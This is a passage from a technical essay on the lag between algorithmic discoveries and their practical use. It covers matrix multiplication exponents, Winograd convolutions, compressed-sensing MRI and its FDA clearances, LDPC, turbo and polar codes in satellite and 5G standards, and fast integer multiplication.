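Theorists have meanwhile been lowering the exponent. It cannot go below 2, because a program has to write down all n² entries of the answer. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021). These are some of the main steps, mostly from the list in Zadeh's *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026):

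| Year | Who | Exponent below |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.371160 |

The much lower exponent of 9/4 is one of the AI-generated results that a later section covers.

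All the improvements in the table since 1986 use Strassen's "laser method", which extracts many separate matrix multiplications from one large algebraic object. The recent ones come from tuning a set of numbers that describe how to do this extraction. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) increased that set from about 25,000 numbers to 7 million. They searched for good values with machine learning techniques, then used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that rewrites programs, to improve the search. About 60% of their gain came before they used AlphaEvolve.

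The new method lowered the 2025 record for the exponent by 0.000162. If both methods had the same constant factor, matrices would need about 5 × 10²⁶ rows for the new one to save 1% of the operations. Nobody has a practical implementation of any method in this line from Coppersmith and Winograd onwards, and the methods' constant factors are too large for one to be useful at any realistic matrix size.

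Josh Alman and Hantao Yu explain where those constants come from in *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication*. Strassen's algorithm works on a 2 × 2 grid of blocks. An algorithm that uses t multiplications on an s × s grid has an exponent of log_s(t), but with the usual recursion its constant factor also grows like s². The smallest known algorithm with a better exponent than Strassen's uses a 12 × 12 grid and 1,040 multiplications. It lowers the exponent by about 0.01 and makes the constant about 36 times larger. For n × n matrices, it is therefore faster than Strassen's only when n^0.01 is greater than 36, which means n must exceed about 4 × 10¹⁵⁵. Without rounding the exponents, the crossover is about 10¹³³, which is also far too large to be practical.

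The record methods need far larger grids. Alman and Yu estimated that with Coppersmith and Winograd's approach, even an exponent of 2.5 would require s to be greater than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Several steps in the construction contribute:

- Some of the recipes are only approximate. They contain a small number ε, and the answer becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero. Dividing by a tiny ε magnifies rounding errors, while removing ε takes extra multiplications that become negligible only on enormous grids.
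- The construction produces many separate multiplications at once. Turning them into one large multiplication without losing the better exponent again takes enormous grids.
- It uses sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. Such sets become dense enough only when the numbers are very large, and the matrices have to be exponentially larger still.

Alman and Yu show how to avoid most of the growth from the first two steps. For a general recipe, they reduce the constant from about s² to a quantity that grows more slowly than any fixed power of s. For a method in the record family whose exponent is within ε of the record, they reduce a constant of at least C to about C to the power ε², up to a fixed multiple in the exponent. With ε = 0.1, the new constant could have about a hundredth as many digits. In exchange, a lower-order term in the running time, proportional to n², gets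 a much larger constant.

Alman and Yu do not claim that their result is practical. It still relies on the evenly-spaced-number step, and other mathematicians have shown that the sets used in that step cannot be made much denser. They think a practical method would probably have to do without it. The result is an advance on the third of Lipton's routes to usefulness, in which later work improves a first version that was too slow to use, but it is still far from a program anyone would run.

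### Winograd's convolution identities

Winograd also found shortcuts for small convolutions, and those did come into wide use. He published them around 1980. In a neural network for images, a convolution slides a small filter over a picture. In one dimension, a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ turns four neighbouring inputs into two outputs:

y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂
y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂.

That takes six multiplications. Winograd's version takes four:

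m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀
m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2
m₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂,

with y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The network uses the same filter at every position, so the program can calculate the sums of weights once and reuse them.

For a 3 × 3 image filter, applying the same trick in both directions produces four outputs with 16 multiplications instead of 36. This 2.25-fold reduction is about what six ideal levels of Strassen's method would give, and it needs only a 4 × 4 patch of the image.

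Programmers adopted the identities for neural networks around 2015, about 35 years after Winograd published them. There was little demand for most of that time. Image-recognition networks built almost entirely from 3 × 3 filters became popular only in 2014, so adoption followed that demand by a year or two. Sidebottom reports that several neural-network chips now include Winograd's convolution method, although their makers have not used the same idea for ordinary matrix multiplication.

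## Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing reduces the number of measurements needed, whereas the methods described so far reduce computation. It takes more computation than the method it replaces, but it can rebuild a signal or picture from far fewer measurements than the number of values in it, if most of those values are zero or become zero when the signal is described differently. Its best-known use is in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where fewer measurements mean a shorter scan. About twelve and a half years passed between the first theorem, in a manuscript dated June 2004, and the first US clearance of a commercial MRI product that used it.

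### Three numbers from two sums

Suppose a signal consists of three numbers, a, b and c, but an instrument can measure only a + c and b + c. Both readings are 3. Many signals fit, including (3, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3). A traditional rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (1, 1, 2). Compressed sensing picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is (0, 0, 3). This is the right answer if only one number is nonzero, and compressed sensing can recover any such signal from these two measurements.

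For a signal x with n values and m measurements, the problem is to

minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| subject to Ax = y,

where y lists the readings and each row of A describes one measurement. This is a linear program in disguise, so the solvers described earlier can handle it. Searching directly for the signal with the fewest non-zero values would mean checking an exponential number of combinations.

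Compressed sensing requires sparsity and incoherence. A signal is sparse if only k of its n values differ from zero. Few photographs are sparse as pixels, but most are nearly sparse as wavelets, which describe a picture as a sum of small patterns of different sizes. Measurements are incoherent if each one mixes many of the components. An instrument that measured one component at a time would mostly record zeros and would probably miss the few nonzero ones.

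Random mixtures are incoherent enough with overwhelming probability. As Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, explain, they work once

m ≥ C·k·log(n/k),

where C is a constant, and no other scheme can give the same guarantee with substantially fewer measurements. In their example, a picture of about a million pixels has 25,000 non-zero wavelet components, and the method recovers it perfectly from 96,000 measurements. Here k·log(n/k) is 25,000 × ln 40, or about 92,000, so C is close to 1. In practice, about four measurements per non-zero component are usually enough.

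Real pictures also contain many small components, and real instruments add noise, so the method would have been useless in a hospital without a limit on the error these cause. A further theorem shows that the error is at most a fixed multiple of what the small components contribute, plus a fixed multiple of the noise. Both multiples are typically small, around 6 or less in one case that Candès and Wakin give.

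### From seismology to the 2004 theorem

Geophysicists used the sum of absolute values long before anyone proved these theorems. Candès and Wakin cite papers on this from 1973 and 1986. Geophysicists send sound into the ground to find the depths where one layer of rock meets another, and the signal is sparse because there are few such depths. At the time, geophysicists lacked a general account of how many measurements the method needs.

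That account grew out of a surprising experiment. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candès, Romberg and Tao (2004) took a standard test image for medical scanners and kept only the frequencies along 22 lines through its Fourier transform. Setting the missing frequencies to zero, roughly what standard methods did, left severe streaks and smears. When they instead looked for the picture that matched the known frequencies and had the least total change between neighbouring pixels, they recovered the original exactly.

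They then proved that minimising the sum of absolute values recovers a sparse signal from a random set of its frequencies, with high probability. The randomness matters because some sets of frequencies contain no information about the signal. For example, a signal of 100 equal spikes, evenly spaced over 10,000 positions, is exactly zero at 9,900 of its 10,000 frequencies, so measuring only those would give nothing but zeros. A random set is very unlikely to miss all of the other 100.

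As with LLL, the method worked much better than its proven guarantee. With the constant in the 2004 manuscript, the theorem requires about 400 measured frequencies for each non-zero value in a signal of 1,000 values, which would make it almost useless as a guide to scanning. In the experiments, eight per non-zero value were enough more than 90% of the time.

The manuscript appeared in a journal in February 2006. Two months later David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, published a related theory in *Compressed Sensing*. He asked why anyone should collect all of a picture's data when compression software will throw most of it away. He also proved that choosing each measurement based on the earlier ones would hardly help, so an operator can fix the whole sampling pattern before the scan starts.

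### Why MRI was a good fit

An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of an image, and an FFT normally turns the complete set into a picture. Collecting the full set is slow, and the patient has to lie still. Lustig, Donoho and colleagues argue in *Compressed Sensing MRI* that the method suits these machines because medical images compress well and scanners already record mixtures of pixels instead of individual ones.

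Choosing frequencies completely at random was impractical for scans of a single flat slice. In a three-dimensional scan, however, the machine collects the data line by line and can skip any of the lines. Lustig, Donoho and Pauly's *Rapid MR Imaging with "Compressed Sensing" and Randomly Under-Sampled 3DFT Trajectories* (2006) tested this by deleting 80% of the lines from an existing scan of blood vessels, keeping more of those near the centre, where the low frequencies are. The reconstruction was similar in quality to the full scan, so a real scan could in principle have taken a fifth of the time. But their program took 120 minutes to reconstruct one volume of 128 × 128 × 256 points.

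In 2007, Lustig and colleagues published a fuller paper, usually known as "Sparse MRI", in which they worked out practical sampling patterns and applied them to scans of the brain as well as blood vessels.

In *From Blackboard to Bedside*, a note for a briefing to the US Congress, Donoho (2017) argues that the theorems mattered mainly because they persuaded people. Isolated experiments had already produced faster scans, but MRI researchers did not know how far to trust them. A proof that covered a broad class of images convinced some of them to commit to the idea. This is plausible, although Donoho is not neutral. GE and Siemens license his Stanford patents on compressed sensing, according to MSRI's *Blackboard to bedside* (2017), the organisers' page for the briefing.

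### What filled the decade

Siemens and GE both sold compressed sensing as software for scanners they already made, so new scanning hardware does not explain the delay. GE's version was for volumetric scans, in which skipping lines had been practical since 2006.

Reconstruction time was an obstacle at first, because a radiology department cannot wait two hours for each volume, especially if the purpose is to scan more patients. By 2017 the Siemens product reconstructed images on the scanner itself.

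Development and testing in hospitals was the longest of the recorded stages. At Siemens, engineer Michael Zenge led the work of adapting the method to the company's scanners, and his colleague Michaela Schmidt improved the images and had cardiologists test them (Siemens, 2017). Clinics began testing in early 2012, five years before the product was available. Selected customers had also used an unfinished version for research for years (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2017).

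Official dates show that regulatory reviews were much shorter than the years Donoho told Congress it takes to seek approval. Slow uptake in medicine is usually attributed to regulatory approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Siemens's software for filming the beating heart on 27 January 2017, according to the letter in Innolitics' *MAGNETOM Aera and MAGNETOM Skyra with syngo MR E11C* (2017). It cleared GE's HyperSense on 20 April, according to the clearance letter from FDA (2017). The table adds two later Siemens clearances, from FDA (2018) and 510k Database's *K173617 MAGNETOM Vida with Compressed Sensing GRASP-VIBE* (2018). The date the FDA received GE's application is from 510k Database's *K162722 HyperSense* (2017).

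| Product | Application | Clearance | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens heart films, two scanner models | 22 November 2016 (date of Siemens's summary) | 27 January 2017 | 66 |
| GE HyperSense | 29 September 2016 | 20 April 2017 | 203 |
| Siemens heart films, more models | 21 November 2017 | 13 February 2018 | 84 |
| Siemens GRASP-VIBE | 22 November 2017 | 30 March 2018 | 128 |

The slowest of these reviews took less than seven months. Collecting evidence before applying could have taken the companies much longer, but the FDA did not demand large trials. All four products went through a route that only requires a company to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Siemens submitted sample images and measurements of the heart's left ventricle, with no clinical trial. GE submitted a journal article and a study of how clearly readers could make out anatomical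 features.

Philips announced US clearance for its version, Compressed SENSE, in June 2018 (*Philips Receives FDA 510(k) for Ingenia Elition MR System*, Imaging Technology News, 2018). By then three major manufacturers offered the method, so 2018 is a reasonable date for general adoption among suppliers, 14 years after the 2004 manuscript. Hospitals took longer because they had to upgrade or replace old scanners.

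### How much faster the scans became

According to Donoho, Shreyas Vasanawala and colleagues cut typical scans from 8 minutes to 70 seconds in a 2009 study at Stanford's children's hospital, a nearly sevenfold speedup, while keeping the images good enough for diagnosis. Doctors also had to sedate restless children much less often as a result. Donoho does not say how many children were in the study or how the doctors judged the images.

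The manufacturers' figures are larger. Siemens Healthineers (2017) reported that a heart scan took 16 seconds instead of four minutes, a factor of 15. A few months earlier, Siemens Healthineers (2016) had reported 25 seconds instead of about six minutes, a factor of 14. But patients hold their breath 10 to 14 times during the conventional four-minute scan, so they must spend much of that time resting between breath-holds. The factor of 15 therefore describes the reduction in the patient's time in the scanner better than the reduction in data. For people too ill to hold their breath, being able to breathe freely during the scan was more important.

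The public evidence on image quality is limited. GE concluded in its summary that HyperSense images were comparable to those from its earlier software, but did not give scores or the number of patients.

Some of the speed of modern scanners comes from parallel imaging, which predates compressed sensing. The scanner records signals from several receiver coils at once, and each coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly. Software uses those differences to fill in skipped measurements. Philips' *Compressed SENSE* describes how the company's product combines parallel imaging with compressed sensing. HyperSense can also run with ARC, GE's version of parallel imaging.

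The fairest measure of compressed sensing is therefore the extra speed it adds to parallel imaging. Haselhoff, in the Philips white paper *Understanding how Compressed SENSE makes MRI faster*, puts this at up to 50%, or up to 40% higher resolution in the same time. These are the manufacturer's upper limits, not averages. Suppose a scan takes 4 minutes with parallel imaging. Compressed sensing would cut it to 2 minutes if "50% faster" means half the time, or to 2 minutes 40 seconds if it means one and a half times the speed. Either gain is valuable to a busy hospital, but much smaller than the factors of 7 to 15 above.

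Philips' *High quality and fast scanning with Compressed SENSE at KCH* (2018) reports that by November 2018, Kurashiki Central Hospital in Japan had put Compressed SENSE into most of its brain, spine, abdominal and heart protocols on one type of scanner. The hospital used some of the extra speed to get sharper images instead of shorter scans.

### Why your phone doesn't have a single-pixel camera

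The best-known demonstration outside medicine was a camera with only one light sensor. Richard Baraniuk and Kevin Kelly of Rice University built it with an array of tiny mirrors that sent random mixtures of the scene to the sensor, one after another. *Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count*, an article in *What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences*, shows a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a soccer ball that the camera took with 1,600 measurements, 39% of the 4,096 that a pixel-by-pixel scan would need.

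An ordinary camera takes all its measurements at once, with millions of cheap pixels. Taking fewer measurements saves almost nothing, and taking them one at a time makes the camera slow. Compressed sensing does not help with storage either. In Candès and Wakin's example, a camera that has already recorded every pixel can keep only the 25,000 largest wavelet components and their positions, while a compressed-sensing camera would have to store 96,000 measurements to get the same picture. Candès and Wakin saw more promise in wavelengths that ordinary silicon sensors cannot detect, where each sensor can be expensive.

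Radio receivers looked like a better prospect, since the chips that digitize fast signals were reaching their limits. Candès and Wakin proposed two circuits that would take fewer samples. In a simulation, they rebuilt a 512-value signal containing two pulses from only 30 measurements. The basic method gave an error of 67%, and a refined version cut this to about 2%. But both designs required new hardware, while an MRI company could try compressed sensing by changing the software on a machine it already sold.

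### Neural networks take over the reconstruction

Compressed sensing fills in missing data with a fixed rule, preferring the sparsest image that fits the measurements. A learned method also lets the scanner skip measurements, but it fills in the missing data with a neural network trained on earlier scans, which can use more detailed information about what such images look like.

Philips combined the two approaches. Imaging Technology News' *Philips SmartSpeed AI-based software receives FDA 510(k) clearance* (2022) describes SmartSpeed as an addition to the Compressed SENSE software. SmartSpeed's network came from a winning entry in fastMRI, a public competition run by Facebook's AI researchers and the hospital group NYU Langone Health.

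Philips advertised SmartSpeed scans as three times as fast, but the comparison was with parallel imaging alone, according to a footnote in Applied Radiology's *Philips’ SmartSpeed AI-Based MR Software Receives FDA 510(k) Clearance* (2022). Philips had already claimed that Compressed SENSE was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as parallel imaging, depending on how one reads "50% faster". If the two claims refer to similar scans, SmartSpeed's neural network added another factor of 1.5 to 2. SmartSpeed received FDA clearance four years after Compressed SENSE, and Philips could sell it to hospitals that already used the older software.

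## Error-correcting codes: turbo, LDPC and polar codes

Radio links, cables and disks all corrupt some of the data they carry. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can find and correct the errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved the best performance any such code could achieve, so engineers knew their target from the beginning. They lacked a decoder that could get close to it with a practical amount of computation.

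Three families of codes now come close to the Shannon limit: low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, turbo codes and polar codes. They serve the same purpose but took very different lengths of time to go from discovery to deployment.

| | LDPC | Turbo | Polar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | 1960 thesis | 1991 simulations | 2008 manuscript |
| Publication | 1962 | 1993 | 2009 |
| Decoder chips | Satellite TV chips by 2005 | By 2004, probably earlier | Research designs by 2014 |
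| Mass-market standard | Satellite TV, drafted 2003 | 3G mobile, about 2000 | 5G mobile, chosen 2016 |
| Mass use | About 2005 | 3G phones in Japan, by 2004 | 5G phones, from 2019 |

### Shannon's limit

For a channel with bandwidth W, signal power P and noise power N, the highest reliable data rate is

C = W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second.

A channel one megahertz wide, with a signal three times as strong as the noise, can carry at most 2 million bits a second. Shannon also proved that almost any long code chosen at random gets close to this rate with hardly any errors. The obvious way to decode such a code is to compare the received signal with every possible codeword, but with codewords of 1,000 bits there could be about 10³⁰¹ to check (Guizzo, *Closing In on the Perfect Code*, 2004).

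Engineers measure a code's remaining gap to the Shannon limit in decibels (dB). A code 3 dB from the limit needs twice the minimum power given by Shannon's formula, and a code 1 dB away needs about 26% more than that minimum.

### Parity checks and iterative decoding

Most codes rely on parity checks, which are rules that certain groups of bits must contain an even number of ones. Science News describes a code that Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published in 1950. It adds three bits to every four, so that these groups all have an even count:

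- bits 1, 2, 3 and 5
- bits 1, 2, 4 and 6
- bits 2, 3, 4 and 7.

The message 1011 becomes 1011000. If noise flips the third bit, the first and third groups have an odd number of 1s, while the second still has an even number. Only the third bit belongs to the first and third groups but not the second, so the receiver flips it back.

This works for one error in seven bits. For long blocks with many errors, modern decoders start from uncertain guesses and improve them in rounds. Suppose the data bits 1, 0, 0 and 1 fill a two-by-two square, and the sender adds a parity bit for each row and each column. All four parity bits are 1. The receiver gives each bit a number that is positive if the bit is probably 1 and negative if it is probably 0. A number further from zero means more confidence. The parity bits all arrive as a clear +5, but noise has flipped both bits in the top row.

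| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Received | −2 | +1 | −5 | +4 |
| After the row checks | −3 | +3 | −9 | +9 |
| After the column checks | +2 | −2 | −6 | +6 |
| After a second round | +7 | −7 | −8 | +8 |

For each bit, a check adds a vote for the value that would make the count of ones even. The vote is only as strong as the least certain of the other bits in that check. The row checks make things worse here, because two errors in the same row leave its count even. But each column contains only one error, so the column votes correct both errors. In the second round, the decoder replaces all the votes with new ones based on the improved numbers. When it recalculates a check, it leaves out that check's previous vote to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

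### Gallager's thesis

Robert Gallager designed LDPC codes as a doctoral student at MIT. "Low-density" means that each parity check covers only a few bits. As a result, the number of links between bits and checks grows in proportion to the block length instead of its square, so each round of decoding takes little computation. Gallager also worked out the iterative decoder, and in his simulations the codes came very close to Shannon's limit.

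Decoding LDPC codes still took far too much computation for the time. Gallager told Science News in 2005 that the biggest computer at MIT in the early 1960s was about as powerful as a mobile phone. The company Codex held the patents on his codes but sold hundreds of decoders for simpler ones. David Forney, who worked there, admitted with some embarrassment that Codex never seriously considered using the LDPC patents.

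### Turbo codes

Claude Berrou, a circuit designer, and Alain Glavieux taught electronics at an engineering school in Brest, France, and were outsiders to coding theory. While studying an existing decoder that reduced the noise in a signal, Berrou wondered whether feeding its output back in would reduce the noise further. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, trace turbo codes to that question. The codes are named after the turbocharger because the feedback resembles the way it uses an engine's exhaust to push in more air.

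A turbo encoder sends the data with two sets of parity bits. It calculates one set from the data in its original order and the other from the data in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set, and the two decoders exchange confidence values, usually for four to ten rounds, until they agree.

Berrou and Glavieux ran their first simulations of turbo codes in 1991 and patented the method before presenting it at a conference in Geneva in 1993. Their simulation results were impressive, but they had no full theory to explain them. Many experts assumed they had made a 3 dB error, and some didn't bother to read the paper. Other laboratories confirmed the results within a year.

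The simulated code came within 0.5 dB of the limit for codes of its type, at an error rate of one bit in 100,000. NASA's standard code needed about 1.6 dB more, or roughly 45% more energy per bit. Costello and Forney add that the two decoders did about the same amount of work, so users could save power without much more computation.

Engineers first used turbo codes mainly in satellite links. Space agencies have good reason to adopt better codes early, because a gain of a fraction of a decibel matters a lot to them and they can use a large decoder on the ground. The European Space Agency's SMART-1 probe, launched in September 2003, was the first to use turbo codes in space. By March 2004, Japanese 3G phones were using them for pictures, video and e-mail. The lag from the Geneva paper was therefore at most 11 years, and probably closer to eight, since Japan's first 3G network opened in October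 2001. Voice calls kept an older code because the repeated rounds of turbo decoding took too long for conversation.

### Why LDPC codes waited

The success of turbo codes made researchers look at iterative decoding again. In the mid-1990s David MacKay at Cambridge and Daniel Spielman at MIT independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's. Other researchers soon improved them by including some bits in more checks than others. The decoder settles the bits with more checks first, then uses them to settle the rest. In simulation, one such code with blocks of 10 million bits came within 0.04 dB of the limit, meaning it needed less than 1% more power than the theoretical minimum.

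Slow hardware is a good explanation for the first part of the wait, as it was for the FFT. Costello and Forney estimate that the technology of 2006 was about a million times faster than that of 1971. They find it easy to understand why nobody wanted LDPC codes in the 1960s and 1970s, but much harder to understand why researchers kept ignoring them until the mid-1990s.

One reason is that the existing codes were good enough that most customers had little reason to look further. In the 1970s NASA adopted a combination of two of them, a Reed–Solomon code and a convolutional code, that came within about 2.5 dB of the limit. Compact discs also use Reed–Solomon codes, and a relatively cheap decoder chip for the convolutional code existed by about 1975.

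Engineers on the Galileo mission did need more, however, because the spacecraft's main antenna failed to open and they had to get its data back over a much weaker link. Around 1992 they reprogrammed the spacecraft with an elaborate version of the established codes and built a special decoder that tracked 16,384 possible states. Although they had both the need and the computing power for something better, they stayed with the kind of code they knew.

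Michael Tanner's 1981 paper is the best evidence that researchers neglected Gallager's codes. Tanner generalised the codes and pointed out that their decoders would suit integrated circuits, because the decoders repeat one simple operation many times in parallel. Researchers largely forgot his paper too. Most textbooks of the period covered only algebraic codes, whose designers tried to make every pair of codewords as different as possible, a standard by which turbo codes do rather badly.

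Patents explain little of the delay in adopting LDPC codes. Codex held the LDPC patents in the 1960s, and US patents then lasted 17 years, so they must have expired by the mid-1980s. Patents mattered more after LDPC codes were rediscovered. France Télécom owned the turbo patents in Europe and the United States, while anyone could use LDPC codes for free. Guizzo thought this might be their biggest advantage, and it may have helped them compete with turbo codes.

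The delay can therefore reasonably be divided into about 20 years of waiting for hardware and about 15 years of neglect. The neglect did less harm because good codes already existed.

### Fourteen square millimetres of silicon

LDPC codes first reached a mass market through satellite television. In 2003 the DVB Project, an industry group that writes broadcasting standards, developed DVB-S2 to succeed its earlier satellite standard. According to Morello and Mignone, engineers at the Italian broadcaster RAI, the group used computer simulations to compare seven proposed codes, all with iterative decoding. Each decoder had to fit on 14 square millimetres of silicon, using the chip technology of the time, and the group would select the code that came closest to Shannon's limit.

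An LDPC code with 64,800-bit blocks won, and the finished system operates 0.7 to 1.2 dB from the limit. Its decoder had to handle far more data than any decoder Gallager could have built, yet it fitted in a consumer receiver.

DVB-S2 carries 20% to 35% more data than the old standard under the same conditions. In one of Morello and Mignone's examples, a satellite channel goes from 33.8 to 46 million bits a second, enough for ten television programmes instead of seven. Part of that 36% gain comes from sending about 12% more symbols per second through the same channel, which leaves roughly 21% for better coding.

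The European Telecommunications Standards Institute ratified DVB-S2 in 2005. By then several chip and equipment makers had announced products, and DirecTV and BSkyB were planning services, according to TV Technology's *ETSI Approves DVB-S2 Standard*. Mass use therefore came about 45 years after Gallager's thesis but only about ten years after the rediscovery. Satellite television may not have been the first deployment. The company Digital Fountain sold related codes for sending large files over the internet, where the problem is missing packets rather than noise.

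Other standards soon adopted LDPC codes. By 2007 they included 10-gigabit Ethernet and the wireless standard WiMAX, according to Ohtsuki. Wi-Fi added the codes as an option in 2009.

### Polar codes

Polar codes had the proof that turbo codes lacked. Erdal Arıkan, a professor at Bilkent University in Turkey, found a way to turn many identical noisy channels into a mix of very good and very bad ones.

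Suppose a channel loses half the bits at random, and the receiver knows which ones are missing. To send two bits u and v, the sender transmits v and the parity of u and v, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out u, so it fails with probability 3/4. Once it knows u, it can recover v from either transmission, so it fails only if both are missing, with probability 1/4. Applying the same step again gives four bits with failure probabilities of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. The average is still 1/2, but the probabilities are more spread out.

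Arıkan (2008), in *Channel polarization*, proved that repeating the code's combining step enough times makes almost every bit position either nearly perfect or nearly useless for carrying data. The sender puts data in the good positions and fixed values in the others. For a large class of channels, the share of good positions approaches the highest rate possible with equally frequent zeros and ones. Encoding and decoding a block of N bits each take on the order of N log N steps, the same growth as the FFT.

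The proof applies as blocks grow ever longer, but phones use short ones. At those lengths Arıkan's simple decoder makes too many mistakes, so engineers turned to list decoding, which keeps several candidate messages until the end. UC San Diego holds a patent on polar coding technology and licensed it to Samsung for 5G. Clarke's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes* reports that Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, had seen the potential of polar codes by 2010.

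### The 5G decision

3GPP, the international body that writes mobile phone standards, had to choose codes for 5G in 2016. It wanted data rates of up to 20 billion bits a second. All the candidate codes could get reasonably close to Shannon's limit, so companies argued mostly about speed, delay, chip area, energy use and the ability to handle many block lengths.

AccelerComm et al.'s *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a proposal from eight organisations including Ericsson, Sony and LG, quotes what the participants had already agreed:

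- Commercial LDPC chips handled several billion bits a second, but with less flexibility than 5G needed.
- Turbo codes were flexible and widely used but could not reach the required speeds.
- Polar codes had no commercial implementations at all.

The eight wanted LDPC and turbo codes together. Huawei, ZTE, Deutsche Telekom and more than 20 others wanted polar codes for data.

AccelerComm's *On the maturity of polar decoders* (2016) surveyed more than 150 hardware designs from academic papers. Only two papers reported speeds above 20 billion bits a second. Both designs kept only one candidate message, but a polar decoder needed to keep 32 to match the error rates of the other codes. AccelerComm was campaigning for turbo codes and wanted 3GPP to drop polar codes, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of polar codes. But the agreed statement that no commercial polar decoder existed supports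 its main point.

3GPP had scheduled the decision on data for October in Lisbon, but reached the full agreement a month later in Reno. It chose LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control messages, the short instructions that a phone and a base station exchange to manage the connection. It dropped turbo codes, which had been in use since 3G. In a comment on the blog 3G4G (2016), an attendee mentioned three companies that presented polar decoders in Reno, two of them with chip results.

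There were sound technical reasons for this division. A later 3GPP working document attributes the choice of polar codes to their low error rates on short blocks with a lot of redundancy. In 5G their blocks are at most 1,024 bits long, so the decoder doesn't have to be extremely fast. Bargaining probably played a part too. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), a consultancy report on the Reno meetings, called the result "an agreement of sorts".

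### Why committees set the dates

A phone maker cannot switch codes alone, because every base station has to decode its phones' signals, whereas Maple's developers only had to change their own program to adopt a better method for factoring polynomials. Companies therefore agree on a code first and then build chips for it. The technical standard for polar codes came before any known commercial product, which reversed the usual order.

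Mobile standards also change only about once a decade, so a code left out of one standard has to wait for the next. 3GPP considered LDPC codes for 4G but kept turbo codes and improved how they scramble the bits. That decision delayed LDPC codes on mobile networks by about ten years, although satellite receivers were already using them.

Once a standard includes a code, the code's supporters can argue that devices will need the hardware for it anyway. AccelerComm et al.'s *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) made this case for turbo codes, because many 5G phones would still have to connect to 4G networks. The argument failed in 2016, when turbo codes were too slow for the 5G target. LDPC codes are the incumbent for 6G, and a 2026 draft from 3GPP discusses extending the 5G versions to a wider range.

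## Multiplying large integers and testing primes

Unlike phone makers, the developers of a software library can change how it multiplies whole numbers without consulting anybody, because every correct method gives the same answer. They can even include several methods and have the library select one based on the size of the numbers. Developers choose these methods almost entirely for speed, yet the two with the slowest-growing running times known by 2021 are not in everyday use. Similarly, ordinary software for testing primes does not use a famous 2002 theorem.

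### Three products instead of four

A processor can multiply two 64-bit numbers, each about 19 digits long, in one instruction, but multiplying longer numbers requires a program. The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes n² products for two n-digit numbers. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that the number of steps in any method must grow at least as fast as n². Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in his seminar, disproved this within about a week by finding a faster method, which appeared in print in 1962.

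Take 47 × 82. Karatsuba's method needs three products:

1. The tens digits give 4 × 8 = 32.
2. The units digits give 7 × 2 = 14.
3. The differences give (4 − 7) × (8 − 2) = −18.

The schoolbook method gets the middle part of the answer from two more products, 4 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 64. Karatsuba's method gets it from numbers already computed, as 32 + 14 − (−18) = 64. The answer is 3,200 + 640 + 14 = 3,854.

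Saving one multiplication isn't worth the extra additions for numbers this short. But each "digit" can itself be a long number, and the same method can be used to multiply those. Halving two 1,024-digit numbers ten times leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 single-digit products instead of 4¹⁰, which is more than a million. The number of products grows as the number of digits raised to the power log₂3, or about 1.585, instead of 2. Strassen's method for matrices, which replaces eight multiplications with seven, later followed the same pattern.

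### From three pieces to thousands

Andrei Toom in 1963 and Stephen Cook in 1966 extended the idea to more pieces. For example, 123,456 can be split into 12, 34 and 56 and written as the polynomial 12x² + 34x + 56 with x = 100. The product of two such polynomials has five coefficients, which can be determined from its values at five points. The program evaluates both polynomials at five small values of x, multiplies the results in pairs, and calculates the coefficients from these products. This takes five long multiplications instead of nine.

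With k pieces, the method needs 2k − 1 products instead of k², so its exponent is log(2k − 1)/log k. This is 1.465 for three pieces and 1.404 for four, and it approaches 1 as k grows. But evaluating and interpolating the polynomials takes more additions as k grows, which makes a large k impractical.

Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen got around this in 1971 by using a fast Fourier transform for both steps. Their better-known method also avoids the rounding errors of complex numbers by calculating with remainders. With remainders after division by 17, for example, 2⁴ = 16 counts as −1 and 2⁸ counts as 1, so multiplying by 2 acts like an eighth of a turn. Multiplying by a power of 2 only shifts the bits of a number, which is much faster than a full multiplication.

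At around a billion bits, the method reduces one product to 32,768 products of 65,536 bits each, which it can reduce in the same way. Each level cuts the length to roughly its square root, which halves the logarithm in n log n, but padding the pieces with zeros doubles the data, so every level takes about the same time. There are about log₂log₂n levels, so the running time for n-bit numbers grows as n log n log log n.

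### Where GMP changes method

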